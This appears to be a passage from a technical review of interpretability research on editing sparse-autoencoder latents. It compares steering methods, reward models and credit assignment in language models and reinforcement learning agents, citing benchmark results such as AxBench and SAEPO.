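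If the recordings include actions and rewards, the researcher can use the formulas derived earlier to compute the change in the TD error for each transition from the same runs. The researcher can apply the same procedure to a robot policy without a value output by comparing the movements it proposes for each recorded image.

A recurrent agent complicates this because its output also depends on its memory. The researcher can restore the recorded memory before every step, so any difference comes from the edit at that step alone, or keep the edit in place through the whole recorded sequence so that its effects build up. The first method isolates the direct effect, but it could miss much of what happens in a network like the Sokoban agent's, which develops plans over several steps.

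Some existing experiments already use fixed states. Mini and colleagues compared action probabilities on the same squares of the same mazes, and Taufeeque and colleagues tested their edits to the next move on recorded transitions. Demircan and colleagues had similarly fixed inputs in Llama's grid task, where the model read the recorded moves of other agents. Measuring the critic's output as well would take little extra work in the maze and Sokoban agents.

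Testing an edited agent on fixed states can also understate the damage. If the agent turns the wrong way at a junction in a recorded game, the next state puts it back on the correct route, so the mistake counts only once. In a real game, the agent might never find its way back. Fixed states can exaggerate damage too, since an agent that hesitates for a step in a real game may lose almost nothing. A fall in the Q-value of the correct turn and a fall in the final score are therefore separate results, and an experiment needs both recorded states and real games to connect them.

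## What carries over from steering language models

Most methods for editing latents come from research on language models. Researchers there often edit a latent primarily to change what the model writes (feature steering), and only secondarily to learn what the latent does in the model. Research on the maze agent also helped start the practice of steering language models.

### Two lines of descent

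Sparse autoencoders come from dictionary learning, and their decoder directions form the dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Anthropic, 2023) used them to learn a dictionary for a small language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and clamped single latents to change its output.

Wu and colleagues give the formula for this kind of clamping. The researcher finds the highest activation *m<sub>j</sub>* that the latent reaches on ordinary text, chooses a factor α, and fixes the latent at α times that value:

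$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\alpha\, m_j - z_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

This is an error-preserving clamp whose value is a multiple of the latent's maximum. If the maximum is 8 and α is 5, the latent stays at 40 on every token.

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same kind of clamp on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. When they clamped a latent for "China" and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City and other sights in Beijing. With a latent for "alcohol" clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir", then added a reminder to drink responsibly.

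If Demircan and colleagues followed the Claude work's convention when they edited Llama's TD latent, their value of −10 could be a multiple of the latent's highest activation. The edit would then be a clamp rather than the scaling that the conference version describes.

The second line of work, activation steering, needs no autoencoder. It adds a fixed vector to the activations, often the average activation on inputs that contain a concept minus the average on inputs that don't. According to the historical notes by Wu and colleagues, researchers first used such differences in 2016, to change the output of image generators, and others trained steering vectors for language models in 2022. The maze-agent experiments followed soon after, and variations spread through AI safety research from late 2023.

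Turner, Mini and MacDiarmid helped write both the maze study and *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). MacDiarmid later worked on the Claude 3 Sonnet study.

### Whether latents steer well

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering methods under the same conditions. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from labels that a language model had written for the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders.

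In the steering task, the edited model follows ten general instructions for each concept. Another language model grades every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (*C*), follows the instruction (*I*) and reads fluently (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any grade is zero, the score is zero. In the later tests by Jørgensen and Hansen, which used the same scoring, the answer about Beijing got 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so it scored 0. The "Bonsoir" answer got 2, 2 and 1, which gives 1.5.

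Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method, chose the best strength on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. A separate task tested how well each method detects whether a text contains a concept. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
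| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The bottom two rows are the most relevant to agents. Using labelled examples, Wu and colleagues found latents that detected the concepts much better than the ones with the published labels but steered no better. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worst of the methods in the table. Likewise, a latent picked for its correlation with the TD error may not steer the agent well, as the comparison of discovery scores with editing effects showed.

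These latent scores come from adding the decoder direction. Clamping scored about half as high, at 0.088. Wu and colleagues also noticed that small and large clamping values had similar effects, raising the concept grade and lowering the instruction grade. They do not explain this odd pattern, but it is a good reason to test a range of values when clamping a latent in an agent.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that the autoencoders had been underrated. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active predicted whether the post had the tag. They ignored tags with too few posts, dropped latents with little apparent influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They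 then clamped these latents in Gemma-2-9B, choosing from 20 strengths.

With tags from several of the forums, the clamped latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. There, LoRA had scored 0.60 and 0.58 on this model in the two layers, while latents had scored only 0.19 and 0.14. Prompting still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen also did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its own public autoencoders.

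The reason for the improvement is not entirely clear. Jørgensen and Hansen choose a strength for each latent and say this differs from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. Clamping can't explain the improvement either, since it did worse than addition in AxBench. The choice of latents clearly helped, because the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original labels.

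The new concepts may also have been easier, since prompting improved with them too, and a tag like "baseball" is simpler to work into an answer than a label like "error messages related to system calls and file operations". But the gap between latents and prompting mostly closed on the concept grade alone, and easier labels wouldn't explain that by themselves.

The two results are compatible because AxBench tests randomly sampled concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen test the best matches they could find. Unlike Jørgensen and Hansen, a researcher studying the TD error in an agent has a single target chosen in advance and can't switch to another quantity that has better latents.

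### Interpretable latents and useful ones

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model write a description of each latent and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's scoring.

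Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298. This is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders (ignoring ties). The more interpretable of two autoencoders is therefore also better for steering in about 65% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders, where τ was 0.54 with about 50 active latents per token. It stayed positive up to 320 active latents but was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each figure comes from only 15 autoencoders, and only the sparsest group's is statistically significant. The number of active latents matters for agents because researchers working with narrow layers often have to keep a large fraction of the layer's width active.

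Wang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose latents. They amplify one latent, run the model once with and once without the edit, and measure how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens change. The measure is

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability of token *j* and the sum covers the *k* most likely tokens. The latents with the largest change in *C<sub>k</sub>*, in either direction, become the candidates for steering.

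| Selection of latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Earlier score based on the output | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in *C<sub>k</sub>* | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both selection methods clearly help. Wang and colleagues report that theirs improves on the earlier score by 52.52% on average, but the averages in the table imply only about 30%, so the larger figure may be the mean of each autoencoder's percentage gain. They also tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best, which probably makes the gains somewhat larger than they would be on new concepts.

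The paper claims that interpretability stops predicting usefulness once the best latents have been selected, based on a τ of −0.069. This figure measures the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, whereas the first one measured its correlation with the steering score. An autoencoder that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could disappear even if interpretable autoencoders still steered better after selection. Comparing interpretability with the final scores would test the claim directly.

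A similar test is easy to run on an agent by amplifying one latent at a time and measuring how the action probabilities change. This test would detect latents that affect decisions but miss those that raise all Q-values equally.

### From text to values and returns

A latent with a low AxBench score may still be useful for studying a network. Edits score well on AxBench when they make the model mention a concept in answers where it would not normally appear, which requires amplifying the latent. Experiments on agents often test the effect of removing a latent that is already active. The network may depend on that latent even if amplifying it rarely introduces the concept into unrelated text, so AxBench results are more informative about clamping experiments than about ablations.

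The outcome is also much easier to measure in a value network, because researchers can calculate a Q-value or TD error. AxBench needs a language model as a judge, and Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where the judge seemed to be wrong, such as a grade of 0 for "Spain" when the model had switched to Spanish. For an edit at the last hidden layer of a Q-network, researchers can also calculate from the weights exactly how far each Q-value should move, whereas an answer steered toward baseball has no correct amount of baseball to compare against. An experiment on a Q-network can therefore check the size of an edit's effect as well as its direction.

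The return is a less direct measure because, like AxBench's overall score, it combines the intended effect with any general damage. In AxBench, stronger steering lowered the instruction grade for every method. The quadrotors showed a similar trade-off, as some edits improved formation flying but caused many more collisions. AxBench also grades the concept separately, and agent experiments should do the same by reporting the change in the target quantity alongside the change in the return.

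Language models and reinforcement learning agents both feed their outputs back into later inputs. Each word a language model writes becomes part of its own prompt, so one strange word can lead to more. But in AxBench the model writes at most 128 tokens and nothing outside it responds to them, while an agent's environment responds to its actions, sometimes over thousands of steps. The single-pass test by Wang and colleagues avoids this feedback, just as testing an agent on recorded states does.

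Language model researchers can also share autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen were able to challenge AxBench using autoencoders from the same Gemma Scope collection that AxBench used, some with about 131,000 latents. Research groups that study agents usually train a small autoencoder on their own network, so nobody else has labelled or tested its latents. DuPlessie's autoencoder for Ms. Pacman, for example, has 2,048 latents.

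The last difference is how researchers find the latents. A concept label only indicates whether a text is about a topic such as baseball, while a value estimate provides a number at every step, which allows finer comparisons. But the selection methods from language models assume separate examples, such as forum posts, so a researcher would need to add the permutation tests described earlier before using these methods with a TD error.

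### A reward computed from latents

In some language-model systems, latents take part in the reward or the learning signal itself. One of these is a reward model, a network that scores answers so that a language model can learn from the scores. Developers train it on pairs of answers, of which people preferred one. If *r<sub>c</sub>* is the score of the preferred answer, *r<sub>r</sub>* the score of the other one and σ the logistic function, the loss for a pair is

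$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

which falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of latents. They first trained a top-k autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the latents would represent whole sentences rather than single words. They then removed all later layers and the decoder, and attached a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* to each latent *z<sub>i</sub>*:

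$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The score depends only on the latents, so information cannot bypass them through reconstruction error. For every answer, a researcher can list exactly how much each latent added to or subtracted from the score.

One latent, which a language model labelled "harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.000877, so at an activation of 100 it lowers the score by about 0.088. The labels are only approximate. A latent labelled "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but it also activates on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." It may therefore raise the score for polite endings as well as ethical advice.

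Zhang and colleagues edit the weight of a latent rather than its activation. Multiplying the weight by *k* changes the score by

$$\Delta r = (k-1)\,w_i z_i$$

Scaling the latent's activation by *k* would give the same result, because the score depends on the latent only through this product.

Zhang and colleagues selected the latent most associated with safe answers in one set of preferences, multiplied its weight by a constant and tested the result on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The scores of preferred answers to safety questions rose clearly, while those of all other answers, including rejected answers to the same questions, hardly changed. The latent therefore distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones rather than just detecting the topic. They show this as a shift in the distribution of scores, so it is unclear how many pairs of answers the edit would put in the right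 order.

The design did not make the reward model worse. The version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised one lowered the score to 68.4. But Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder while training the reward model and kept updating the layers below it, so a latent in the finished model may no longer represent what it did in the original autoencoder. The labels are reliable only because they come from running the finished model.

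This edit changes the reward itself, unlike the edits to value estimates. Suppose a language model receives its only reward at the end of an answer and a critic estimates the value at each step. Until the critic adapts, the edit changes only the TD error at the final step, by Δr. Further training would then spread the change to the values of earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues tested only the scores and did not train a language model on the edited reward.

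### Credit for single tokens

*SAEPO* reads latents but never edits them. It addresses a problem in training language models on questions with checkable answers, where the reward depends on whether the whole answer is right and doesn't identify which steps helped. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, each token in those two gets an advantage of about 1.73, including tokens in unnecessary steps.

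SAEPO adjusts this advantage separately for every token. An autoencoder converts the model's activation at the token into latents, and the method compares them with the latents at all tokens in the other answers to the same question. It calculates the average similarity to correct answers, *s*⁺, and to incorrect ones, *s*⁻, giving more weight to the closest matches. The score for the token is

$$S = \rho\,(s^+ - s^-)$$

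where ρ is 1 if half of the answers are correct and smaller if the group is unbalanced (0.5 in the example). After standardising the scores to get *Ŝ*, SAEPO adds them to the usual advantage:

$$A = A_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\hat S$$

In the example, with α = 0.5, if a token in a correct answer mostly resembles tokens in wrong answers and has *Ŝ* = −1, it gets 1.23 instead of 1.73. The autoencoder stays frozen during training and is not needed afterward.

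The table shows average accuracy on six sets of math problems.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAEPO | GSPO, a related algorithm | GSPO with SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.6% | 38.7% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 50.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

The improvement is consistent, though some problem sets are small. On one, a single extra correct answer raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. On the smallest model with GRPO, using raw activations instead of latents gave an accuracy of 36.5%, so most of the gain depends on the autoencoder. Reversing the sign of the scores reduced accuracy to 25.5%.

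A token that often appears in correct answers gets extra credit whether or not it helped, so the score is still a correlation. The *SAEPO* study partly tests this by editing the reasoning text. A language model inserted one error into a correct step, such as changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25, or fixed an error in a wrong one. The researchers recalculated the scores and let the model continue 32 times from just after the edit.

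| Edit to the text | Number of edits | Change in the token score (standard deviations) | Correct final answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an error | 304 | −0.58 | 74% and 17% |
| Fixing an error | 120 | +0.16 | 15% and 32% |

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the share of continuations that end correctly directly estimates the state's value under the model's own policy. The token score therefore moves in the same direction as this estimate, at least on average. This is stronger evidence than correlation alone because the researchers caused the change. It shows that the latents respond to errors in the reasoning, but not that the model uses those latents to continue correctly. A researcher could test that by ablating the latents that contribute most to the score and repeating the 32 continuations.

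### A policy that chooses which latent to amplify

Das and colleagues trained a second policy to edit latents in a quadrotor controller. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar in a language model. Their policy is a small network that reads Gemma-2-2B's activation at each token and picks one latent *j* to amplify:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

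The strength *c* is the same for every latent in a given setting, so the policy chooses only which latent to amplify. It starts each answer with a small set of permitted latents, and any latent that becomes active during the answer joins the set. This keeps the policy from choosing the same few latents every time.

Cho and colleagues train the policy with PPO and leave Gemma's weights unchanged. The reward depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A critic, also a small separate network, estimates the final reward from the same activation. The advantage is the reward minus this estimate, *A* = *r* − *V*(**h**), so the critic learns from the final reward rather than from its own estimate of the next state's value, as in TD learning.

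The table shows four of the eight benchmarks, with averages over three runs.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.1% | 55.4% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 54.6% | 55.7% |
| BBQ (social bias, ambiguous questions) | 60.2% | 65.9% |
| HarmBench (resisting harmful requests) | 41.5% | 49.1% |

The chosen latents seem to have improved accuracy on MMLU mainly by getting Gemma to answer in the right format. When Cho and colleagues just restricted the model to the valid answers A, B, C and D, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.19%. The learned policy reached 55.55%, 0.36 percentage points more.

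On HarmBench, always amplifying the most active latent already raised the score to 48.0%, so the learned choice added only about one percentage point. The unedited score also had a standard deviation of 9 points. The bias questions provide the best evidence for learned selection. Amplifying the most active latent or a random one slightly lowered the score on these questions. The policy raised it by 5.7 points, though its results varied by about 3 points between runs.

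The method records which latent the policy amplified at each token, and Cho and colleagues use these records to study where a choice of latent changes the answer. The policy can choose a latent that is inactive at that token, so the records don't show what Gemma normally uses the latent for.

The critic estimates how well the steered model will do, but it is separate from Gemma, which never receives the estimate. Cho and colleagues find that the critic separates right answers from wrong ones fairly clearly on the bias questions but poorly on MMLU. Because the critic and the autoencoder take the same activations as input, the critic's estimates could serve as a target for finding latents related to value. A researcher could use the original critic only to select these latents, then ablate them in Gemma and use the benchmark's own reward to measure whether the answers get worse.
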